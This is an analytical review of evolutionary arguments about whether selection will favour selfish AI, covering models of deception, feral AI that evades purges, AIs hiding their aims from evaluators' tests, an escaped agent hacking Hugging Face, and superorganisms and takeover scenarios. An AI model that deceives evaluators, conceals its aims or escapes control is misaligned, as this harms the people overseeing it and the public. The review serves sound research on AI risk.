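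In his lecture slides, Hendrycks grants that commerce encourages cooperation between unrelated agents, but says that AIs will gain less from dealing with humans as they advance. The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI gives up 5 designs if it does 5 repairs itself. If it gives the person 2 designs to do them instead, the person ends up with 1 more design than they could have made in that hour, and the AI ends up with 3 more than if it had done the repairs.

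The AI's gain is 3% of its hourly output. If it became ten times as productive at both tasks, the same trade would add only 0.3%. Once the gain fell below the cost of dealing with people, the AI would do better to make the repairs itself. It might also do better to use the land and energy that people depend on. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade before such costs, but people may still earn too little to live on.

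People could still matter to AIs because they could fight back. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AI would turn against humanity. In the standard model of animal conflict, two animals that fight over a prize each lose on average if injury does more harm than the prize does good, so a population of only fighters is unstable. The same risk would give an AI a reason for restraint while humans could seriously harm it. Like the gains from trade, this protection weakens as the gap in power grows.

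### Models of humans and AIs evolving together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents the model closest to what Cowen asked for. An AI in this model either puts all its resources into replicating or uses a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. The probability that people reward an AI is s if it helps and 1 − s if it doesn't, where s ranges from 1/2 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect accuracy). A reward raises an AI's replication rate by a fraction B of its normal rate.

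If people can't tell which AIs help, selection eliminates helping. This happens even if the help makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, because lineages that don't help also benefit. So needing people would not be enough to make machines treat them kindly, contrary to Butler's idea. People would also have to favour the particular machines that help them.

When they do so well enough, selection favours AIs that always help. The condition is

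(2s − 1)B ≥ c

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. If helping costs an AI 10% of its resources, a reward of 11.1% is enough when people are 95% accurate. At 75% accuracy they must offer 20%, and at 55% they must offer 100%. This supports Cowen's first suggestion, provided that people reward AIs for actually helping them and not just for seeming to.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each AI gets. Fitness need not rise, since an AI may design successors worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself, fitness approaches the highest level that any line of designs can reach. If deceiving evaluators adds to fitness on top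 of real ability, the winning designs are both capable and deceptive.

For example, an agent with 8 points for ability and 2 for deception beats an honest agent with 9 for ability, but loses to one with 9 for ability and 2 for deception. Selection can therefore favour AI that is both useful and dishonest. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks, without human judgement. The model's result depends on deception always adding to fitness, but deception could reduce fitness if people abandoned agents they caught lying. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and how AIs might adjust to people's behaviour.

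Lo and Zhao find a second way for helping to survive, even without rewards. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. If people restore mainly the copies that helped them, helping acts as insurance. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but if it can't restore itself and people restore only helpful copies, the first failure destroys it. The fastest-growing lineage over the long run therefore helps some of the time. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of an AI's resources, their formula gives the following shares of actions that help humans:

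| Accuracy of human restoration | AIs can't restore themselves | AIs have a tenth of humans' capacity to restore them | AIs have a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So helping disappears long before AIs can do without people entirely. This is the best formal support so far for Hendrycks's claim that reciprocity would fail as AIs became independent. Lo and Zhao also show that selection can favour AIs that invest in repairing themselves over AIs that earn human help, once the investment is productive enough. An increase in the number of AIs can have the same effect, because the same amount of human help is then shared among more of them.

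However, these results assume that, in normal times, customers give no more business to AIs that benefit them than to AIs that don't, which is the opposite of Cowen's first assumption. If customers rewarded helping accurately, and the rewards outweighed the disadvantage of helping, AIs would continue to help even if they could repair themselves. The table therefore gives a lower limit on the amount of helping that selection would favour.

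Lo and Zhao assume in their model that self-directed AI activity reduces human population growth, and that this effect increases as AIs become more numerous relative to humans. If AIs can outgrow humans without human support, and give humans too little help, the human population falls towards zero. This result follows largely from the assumption that AIs harm humans, which critics of Hendrycks dispute. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive humans to extinction in the model, because the number of AIs collapses when there are too few humans to repair them.

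Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, a larger human population could restore more AIs, which made helping people more worthwhile. All the runs began in the same state, but within ten human generations only 52% had reached the level of helping needed for lasting human growth. Early failures could benefit humans by slowing the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to grow. Lo and Zhao say that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate, and they regard its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

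Other recent models are less directly relevant. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) and *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) model mixed groups in which the AIs' behaviour is fixed and only the humans change, by imitating successful players. They can therefore show how AI might affect human cooperation, but they don't model selection among AIs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) models competition between types of AI agent, using payoffs from games between language models. To predict real outcomes with any of these models, researchers would need to know how quickly users drop less successful agents and developers replace them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this intensity of selection as crucial and calls for more work on which parts of evolutionary game theory apply to AI.

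Even where rewarding helpful AIs would work, people might not bother. Judging which AIs help takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. In Lo and Zhao's model, humans inherit one of two types, and only one type directs its support carefully. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the careful type dies out, and AIs then stop helping. The careful type can die out even if it gets some extra benefit, unless it starts with enough people. But people can change such habits within a lifetime, and a government can pay inspectors out of taxes, as it does for other public goods. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result. The problem would return, however, if each government left the inspections to other governments.

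## Does it matter that humans choose which AI systems are copied?

Companies, customers and regulators largely decide which AI systems spread, and few of them want one that deceives people or resists shutdown. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks gives this too little weight.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with one meaning of "natural selection" and ends with another. He begins with Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, although it made many breeds meek and obedient. But his expectation of selfish agents draws on wild organisms, which undergo what Boudry and Friederich call "blind" selection. Nobody chooses which wild organisms reproduce, and the ones that protect themselves and seize resources usually leave the most offspring.

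A population usually counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and animals that escape that control go feral. House cats only partly meet this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems met it easily when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because developers decided which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. However, domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control over which versions it copied.

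### Breeders under pressure

In an appendix, Hendrycks addresses the objection that humans choose which AI systems are copied. He argues that competition leaves a breeder little real choice, so artificial selection has the same result as natural selection would. Suppose a firm prefers a cautious agent, but a rival's reckless agent does the same work for 20% less. If customers go to the cheaper supplier, the firm must adopt the reckless agent or shrink, and the reckless agent spreads in both cases even though people made every decision.

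Boudry and Friederich agree that markets can produce results nobody intended, but point out that competition can also push companies towards safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition between suppliers would lower safety standards.

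Neither aviation nor nuclear power fits AI very well as a comparison. An airline's customers are on board when the plane crashes, whereas a company that uses a reckless agent may profit while strangers bear the losses. Nuclear power is closer, because a meltdown harms people who never chose the supplier. But much of the industry's safety came from strict regulation, and Boudry and Friederich cite an analyst who thinks the rules became strict enough to hold the industry back. A government that feared losing an AI race might refuse to slow its own industry in this way.

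Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between nuclear reactors and AI systems. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might lose its coolant, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a system that does almost any task. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Some breeding experiments went badly, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. They think this ignorance makes breeding riskier but doesn't make it favour selfishness.

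### Traits that nobody chose

Breeders can get traits they never wanted, as the potatoes show. Cattle are a milder case. According to *Grazing Allometry*, a comparison of three breeds, farmers who selected strictly for milk or meat also changed the animals' anatomy and the way they graze. The ability to live on coarse, fibrous fodder declines if breeders don't select for it.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a similar effect in AI agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved a problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewrite of the prompt of one of the five most profitable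 survivors. They never told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the other, agents earned the same 100 units but paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. The initial agents there wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so they lost about 209 units a round and used up their starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. By the end, agents wrote about 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word", and agents that showed no working got most of their sums wrong.

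Accuracy fell even though the market neither rewarded nor penalised it. Random changes to the prompts don't explain the fall, because accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers replaced agents at random, though the rise was not statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish agents Hendrycks describes. But few customers would keep paying for wrong sums, and a fine for errors was enough to produce accurate agents. Both sides can therefore cite the results as support. People who control the selection get the qualities they measure but may lose others, which is a serious problem for work that customers can't easily check.

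### What makes AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues agree that it matters who controls reproduction. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely match the domesticated and feral states that Boudry and Friederich describe, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that humans will stay in control.

Developers already use evolution the way breeders do. They vary a prompt or a whole model, test the variants, keep the best and repeat. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses which agents are copied. Agents need memory and computing time to keep running, and those that obtain them and copy themselves become common. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues, who think the critical milestone may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity. They consider human-level intelligence an arbitrary threshold by comparison.

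Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't enforce the distinction between breeding and ecosystem without something to measure. They propose checking an agent, and the software around it, for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself without a person's help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in its successors.
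- Something generates variation, such as agents that rewrite their own instructions.
- Some variants do better than others, for example by winning customers or evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud servers, robots or the like.

An agent in a sealed laboratory could have the first four properties and evolve under human control. The fifth property matters because it gives the agent somewhere to reproduce outside the laboratory.

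AI could also evolve in ways that animals can't. An AI agent can pass on what it has learned by giving its successors its memories or its retrained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. By contrast, a dog that learns to open a gate doesn't pass the skill to its puppies through its genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolving AI could improve itself by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation.

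Useful traits can also move between lineages. Developers can attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, or merge the weights of two models. Müller and colleagues propose treating both as genetic material. If one agent discovered how to get past a security filter, an unrelated agent could gain the same ability within minutes.

This could make AI evolution very fast, though not all of the speed comes from selection. If every agent learns something and passes it on, the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Defenders can also use the same channels to spread corrections. A company can send a correction to every copy it controls in an afternoon, whereas a dog breeder needs generations to remove a fault from a breed.

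### Cattle, chess and control

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication mainly because farmers and AI developers select for different traits. Farmers select cattle for milk and meat, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. Thousands of years of breeding also made farm animals easier to control. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive capacity, which might help a system deceive them or get around their controls.

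Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger, and the machines now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a poor test of this because a chess program can only play chess. It can't write software, read its developers' emails or persuade anyone of anything. Agents with general abilities might get around controls simply because doing so helped with a task. A reader of Boudry's later essay pointed to OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had no long history of blind selection, so an escape doesn't require one. But the incident isn't evidence that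 selection favours escape, because the agents would also have needed to leave more successors than those that stayed put.

### The exchange in the *Proceedings*

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's objections. He argued that Müller and colleagues had found no case of AI approaching an ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful ones produce more offspring. Boudry still considered this selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests used to measure success.

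Müller and colleagues also point out that no single authority controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, and hobbyists, customers and criminals all influence which versions spread. They see this as more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answers that farms were never centralised either. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and breeds. He suggests that such varied aims should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

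Breeders with different aims may still impose a common pressure without noticing. On Russian fur farms, people chose foxes for their fur, but only foxes that could reproduce in cages left descendants. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that traits typical of domesticated animals appeared even in a line bred for aggression. AI agents also share an environment in which they must all obtain computing power and avoid removal from their platforms, whatever their owners want from them.

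Another objection was that others select among AI models after companies do. A company may favour docile models, but a social network might then favour the ones that hold users' attention, and a criminal the ones that evade filters. Boudry accepts this, but blames the people involved. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, which can be explained without calling the cigarettes selfish. He and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels. It is simpler to say that people like floppy ears than that the dogs' genes use floppy ears to manipulate people. This is a fair criticism of the word "selfish", but it offers little reassurance about the harm, since people can breed dangerous AI on purpose or through carelessness.

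In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even careful breeding can fail, because evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and could miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a model failed disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, and a billion uses would lead to about 1,000 disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that dog breeders had always judged animals by their outward traits. But millions of copies of a popular model may run with the same rare fault, unlike a fault in a single dog.

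They also disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks this principle leaves out the harm of forgoing a technology, and blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Their practical disagreement is therefore smaller than their theoretical one, and is mostly about how close the danger is.

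### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could become dominant and resist being switched off if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. To illustrate this, they quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army walls off a jungle containing millions of robots. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more of their own kind.

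A reader of Boudry's earlier essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because their ancestors lived under human selection. Feral AI might likewise keep some of the docility its developers gave it. But *What do we owe feral animals?* notes that separate feral populations change genetically over time, and AI generations could be very short, so comparable changes in feral AI could happen quickly.

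Removing feral AI could make the remaining agents harder to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose, and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each purge destroys 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones. After three purges, about one ordinary copy and a dozen elusive ones remain. The elusive copies now make up about 93% of the population, up from 0.01%, and if the survivors multiply, almost all the agents in the next outbreak will be hard to find.

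Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. He also argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites depend on their hosts, and feral AI would depend on people only as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories. Boudry admits one important exception, since humans drove many large animals to extinction. He thinks AI would be different because feral systems would face domesticated AI as well as people. That hope is reasonable if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain on our side.

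### An agent that knows what its breeders want

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI agent might work out which traits its breeders are selecting for. If it had aims its developers would reject, it could hide them until nobody could retrain it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they say the argument is close to circular because it starts with a selfish agent to explain how selfish agents would arise.

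Concealment can't explain where the first hidden aim came from, but an explanation by natural selection only has to show why a variant spread. The first agent with a hidden aim might result from an accident of training or from instrumental convergence. The question is whether concealment would then make hidden aims more common.

Suppose developers have 10,000 candidate agents, of which 9,000 are obedient, 900 are openly selfish and 100 are selfish but hide it. A test rejects 95% of the openly selfish agents, and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

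| | Before the test | After the test | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 9,000 | 8,550 | 90% | 98.4% |
| Openly selfish | 900 | 45 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Selfish but concealing it | 100 | 95 | 1% | 1.1% |

The test has removed most of the selfish agents, and two-thirds of those left are deceptive. But deceptive agents have barely increased relative to obedient ones, and repeating the test wouldn't change that. A purge of feral agents targets every copy, so copies that hide have an advantage over all the others. A breeder's test spares obedient agents, so they don't need to hide. Concealed selfishness would take over only if it also brought another advantage, such as better results through unnoticed cheating. Harris's model of self-designing AI includes such an advantage, since deception in it always adds to fitness.

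Boudry and Friederich say that a Darwinian version of this story would need agents to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. This limits the evolutionary argument, but they acknowledge that a single generation of deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any selection.

Boudry goes further and denies that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from fooling birds because it survives to leave offspring. In his view, a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, and it produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, which is full of deception. But in his earlier essay he argues that deception reduces a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that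 show it. If so, a model that deceives without being caught is more likely to keep its traits than one that is caught, so the survival of those traits does depend on how well it deceives.

### AIs that design their own successors

Even if AI systems escaped human control, they might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect that a highly intelligent AI would plan its own development, choosing which features to add or discard, rather than submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. They see this as continuing a trend in which blind selection has become less important on Earth as intelligence has grown in importance. People and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and humans increasingly control their own reproduction and that of their animals.

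A contributor to *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, makes the stronger prediction that superintelligent AIs might be so good at preventing errors, and outside selection on them so weak, that selection would have no measurable effect in our solar system before the end of the sun's life. The contributor expects humans with today's technology to do much worse, with cultures devoted to having as many children as possible becoming dominant within a few thousand generations, even though most people today don't want that.

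Foresight may well keep an AI from accidentally drifting from its own aims. But the AI must still predict how its successors will behave, and if they are more capable than it is, it faces the same problem that human developers face now. Its aims might also be bad for people, so an AI that controls its own evolution could be just as dangerous as one that evolved without foresight.

Foresight within each lineage also does not end competition between lineages. Suppose two AIs both plan carefully. One spends part of its resources on checking that its successors share its values, and multiplies by 1.8 in each generation. The other skips the checks and multiplies by 2. If they start out equal, the lineage that checks makes up only about 0.5% of the total after 50 generations. Selection still determined which kind became common, even though both AIs planned ahead. The AI that checks could foresee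 this and try to stop its rival by agreement or force, but it would then need to control its rival's reproduction as well as its own.

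## What is selected: models, companies or whole societies?

AI agents may compete inside a company that competes with other companies, in a country that competes with other countries. Selection can act at all these levels at once, favouring a trait at one level while opposing it at another. Predictions about which traits will spread therefore depend on the unit of selection, meaning the kind of thing whose differing success drives the change.

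### Spreading in every firm, shrinking overall

Suppose two firms run 100 agents each. Some agents hoard computing time that other agents need, and the rest share it. Hoarders finish more tasks, so managers in both firms make 1.25 times as many copies of a hoarder as of a sharer. But a firm with more hoarders gets less done and grows more slowly. Each sharer leaves one copy in the first firm, where 80 agents hoard, and two in the second, where 20 do.

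| | Agents before | Hoarders before | Agents after | Hoarders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 100 | 80 (80%) | 120 | 100 (83.3%) |
| Second firm | 100 | 20 (20%) | 210 | 50 (23.8%) |
| Both firms | 200 | 100 (50%) | 330 | 150 (45.5%) |

Hoarding became more common in each firm but less common overall, because the firm with fewer hoarders grew faster. The Price equation separates these two effects if we apply it to firms instead of agents, with a firm's growth as fitness and its share of hoarders as the trait. The covariance between growth and hoarder share lowers the overall share of hoarders by about 8.2 percentage points, and the other term, which measures changes within firms, raises it by about 3.6 points.

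This doesn't last, because the better firm slowly fills with hoarders too. If the number of copies a sharer leaves keeps falling linearly as hoarders become more common, the overall share of hoarders drops to 41% after three rounds, returns to 50% after six, and then rises towards 100%. Selection between firms can hold hoarding down permanently only if something keeps it from spreading inside them. For example, a firm could regularly replace all its agents with copies of one agent that shares.

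Strong selection between firms would therefore tend to produce agents that cooperate well within their own firm. These agents might still be bad for everyone else, since a firm may find an agent that never cheats it very useful for cheating customers.

### The candidates

| Unit | What a successor inherits | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The same numbers, or an altered version of them | More copies, more use, more models built from it |
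| Running copy | Weights, instructions and any memory it passes on | Running for longer, or starting more copies that share its memory |
| Prompt or persona | A text, or a manner that another model can imitate | Reuse by people or by other agents |
| Firm | Routines, knowledge, software and capital | Profit, growth, survival, imitation by rivals |
| State | Laws, institutions and territory | Survival, expansion, imitation abroad |
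| Culture | Beliefs, customs and skills that people learn from others | More people who hold them and teach them |

Selection can act on a model's weights or on its running copies, and the two can lead to opposite predictions about shutdown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. If customers pay by the minute, they will prefer a model whose copies finish quickly and stop. Selection among models then favours a willingness to stop, but selection among running copies would favour the ones that keep going. Selection among copies requires that they can pass on their differences. If a copy's memory disappears when it stops, and every new copy starts from the same file, persistent copies have no successors that share their persistence.

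Prompts can evolve while the weights stay the same. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, every agent used the same model, so the silence that spread was a property of the prompts. A prompt can also remain in use after its model is replaced. For example, people who grow attached to a chatbot's persona may paste its instructions into the next model.

Selection among firms and states is probably less able to build complicated new traits. The world has only about 200 states, many of them last for generations, and luck strongly affects which ones do well. Firms are more numerous and fail more often, but they pass on their traits poorly. As the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. A successful bakery may grow or attract imitators but seldom produces a second bakery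 with the same habits. Cultures spread more easily because people can adopt a custom from strangers, though this also makes it hard to say where one culture ends and another begins.

### When many units become one

Evolution sometimes changes the unit that selection acts on. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events "major transitions" in a 1995 book. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes the usual pattern, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole, and can no longer reproduce on their own. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies. According to *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), selection then favours cooperation, division of labour and the suppression of conflict, and the parts tend to become simpler over time.

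Some evolutionary transitions mainly changed how life stores information, such as the move from RNA to the more stable DNA. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey distinguishes these from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI could change how information is stored without creating such a unit, for instance if evolving software became the main carrier of inherited information on Earth but each program still reproduced separately.

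Szathmáry also co-wrote *Evolvable AI* with Müller and a third researcher, and they suggest that AI could mark "a shift in the units and substrates of evolution". They think some current trends resemble earlier transitions. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it less clear what counts as a single AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) replies that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and that they don't yet put AI among the seven or eight transitions of the past four billion years.

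That reply seems right. A team of agents fails the definition's main test, because anyone who controls the team can copy one agent by itself. The earlier transitions also give little reason to expect another. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought those transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more.

Rainey distinguishes transitions that unite relatives, such as the cells of a body, from those that unite unrelated partners. The standard example of the second kind is the complex cell, which arose from two different microbes. For AI, the relatives would be copies of one program, and the unrelated partners would be AIs and people.

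### Superorganisms made of copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considered how copies of one mind might form a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Emulations are software models that would reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. In a talk in January 2010, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

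Shulman's argument starts with the benefits of deletion. People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The operator could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to all of this, but members of a superorganism would not.

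Competition would then spread the arrangement. Operators would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Then even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing power. A country could ban them, but Shulman expects economies of emulations to double in size every few weeks, so a country whose ban slowed its growth would soon fall far behind. If one economy doubled every three weeks and an equally large rival doubled every four, the first would be about 20 times as large as the second after a year.

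Superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of death, but members of a superorganism might see it as only a larger than usual round of deletions, since new hardware would soon let them restore their numbers.

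Some people might already be willing to live this way. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. An operator needs only a few suitable volunteers because it can copy them as often as it likes.

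Kin selection already favours help between identical copies, and Shulman's procedure of frequently replacing them from a saved state also removes the differences that would otherwise build up inside the group. In the example of the two firms, this would stop hoarding from spreading within a firm, and selection would act almost entirely between firms. Shulman thinks the procedure would also make a singleton easier to form, because governments could staff their armies and police with trusted copies and send joint teams to inspect one another. He concludes that emulations reduce the risk of endless competition and increase the risk of a singleton with bad values.

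In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. He argues that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty and shared values are strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. Shared values don't guarantee coordination, and they may be hard to maintain because the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may drift apart as they do. Constantly resetting the parts would prevent this drift but also hold back innovation, because the copy that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist.

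Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop when it could no longer pay for its hardware, much as farmers have long lived with the threat of starvation if their land produced too little. He accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but expects this to make organisations a bit larger than today's, not as large as a civilisation. One reader of his post added that the content of the values matters too, because copies that each valued their own survival above everything else would fight one another despite sharing that value.

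The objection about specialists is weaker for AI than for emulations, because developers can give one set of weights different instructions for each task. But those instructions can also put copies on opposing sides, for example if two rival companies use the same model to negotiate with each other. If each copy serves its employer faithfully, the companies remain the competing units and no superorganism forms. Shulman's outcome requires copies to put their lineage ahead of their employers, which developers and customers have reason to prevent.

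### Humans as parts of something larger

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Szathmáry as warning of a transition in which evolving AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". In that scenario, people and AI are competitors. Rainey suggests they might instead become parts of one evolving individual, and he describes three ways this could begin.

Large AI systems could persist without reproducing, coordinating much of human life while their owners updated them, as companies now update language models. Only people would reproduce, and those who fitted in well with the AI might have more children. Rainey doesn't count this as a full transition, because no combination of human and AI produces offspring.

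If AI systems come to reproduce by themselves, people and these independent lineages of AI might form partnerships that benefit both, as many species do. But the partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need a way to punish cheating or to let each side leave for a better partner.

Society might give each child an AI derived from its parents' AIs, including what those AIs had learned. Families would then differ in their AIs as well as their genes, and selection could act on the combination. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new kind of individual, and notes that parents already pass on devices, accounts and settings.

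In this last case, inherited traits would have to survive software updates. If a family's AI kept 90% of its distinctive traits through each yearly update, only 7% of them would be left for selection to act on after 25 years. Selection would also proceed at the pace of human generations, while developers could redesign everyone's AI many times within one childhood. So this route looks very slow unless the law protects inherited AIs from change.

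Companies could make the transition much faster. Rainey suggests that a firm might store its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules in a portable AI system. The owners could copy the system into a new office and hire new people, and the new firm would resemble its parent. A franchise manual already does some of this, but it leaves far more to the people who use it. With such a system, firms would have the faithful inheritance they now lack, and competition would favour those that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects these firms to choose, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

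He draws a warning from the origin of the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition ends up in charge, so people could create a partnership with AI and end up in the mitochondrion's position.

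AI's origin as a human tool offers no protection either. Some cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils began as an animal's own cells and now spread between animals as independent lineages. But Rainey also describes experiments with microbes in which mutants that exploited a simple group became the way groups reproduced. A product of one's own lineage can therefore become a parasite or a partner. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) reports a similar argument by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who think the outcome depends on how societies govern the integration of AI.

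### Institutions that no longer need people

Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy, but an AI-run firm or state would have no similar reason to keep people if AI could do everything they did. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human work and participation. As AI takes over those roles, people lose much of the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Losses in one area can also lead to losses in another, as when businesses that depend less on people use their wealth to influence laws.

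A state could lose its financial incentive to educate its people if AI companies supplied most of its revenue. Suppose better schools would raise the output of a country's workers by 5% but cost 3% of the government's revenue. If 90% of revenue comes from taxes on human work, the schools raise revenue by 4.5%, which is more than they cost. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on human work only 20%, the schools raise revenue by just 1%. Competition between states would then penalise spending on the schools instead of rewarding it, although voters could still insist on having them.

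Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a related story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies automate their management one after another and trade increasingly with other automated companies, until people can no longer follow or regulate what they do. Their production gradually uses up things people need to live, such as clean water and breathable air. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that would continue whichever agents carried it out, because if one company refused to take part, another would take its business.

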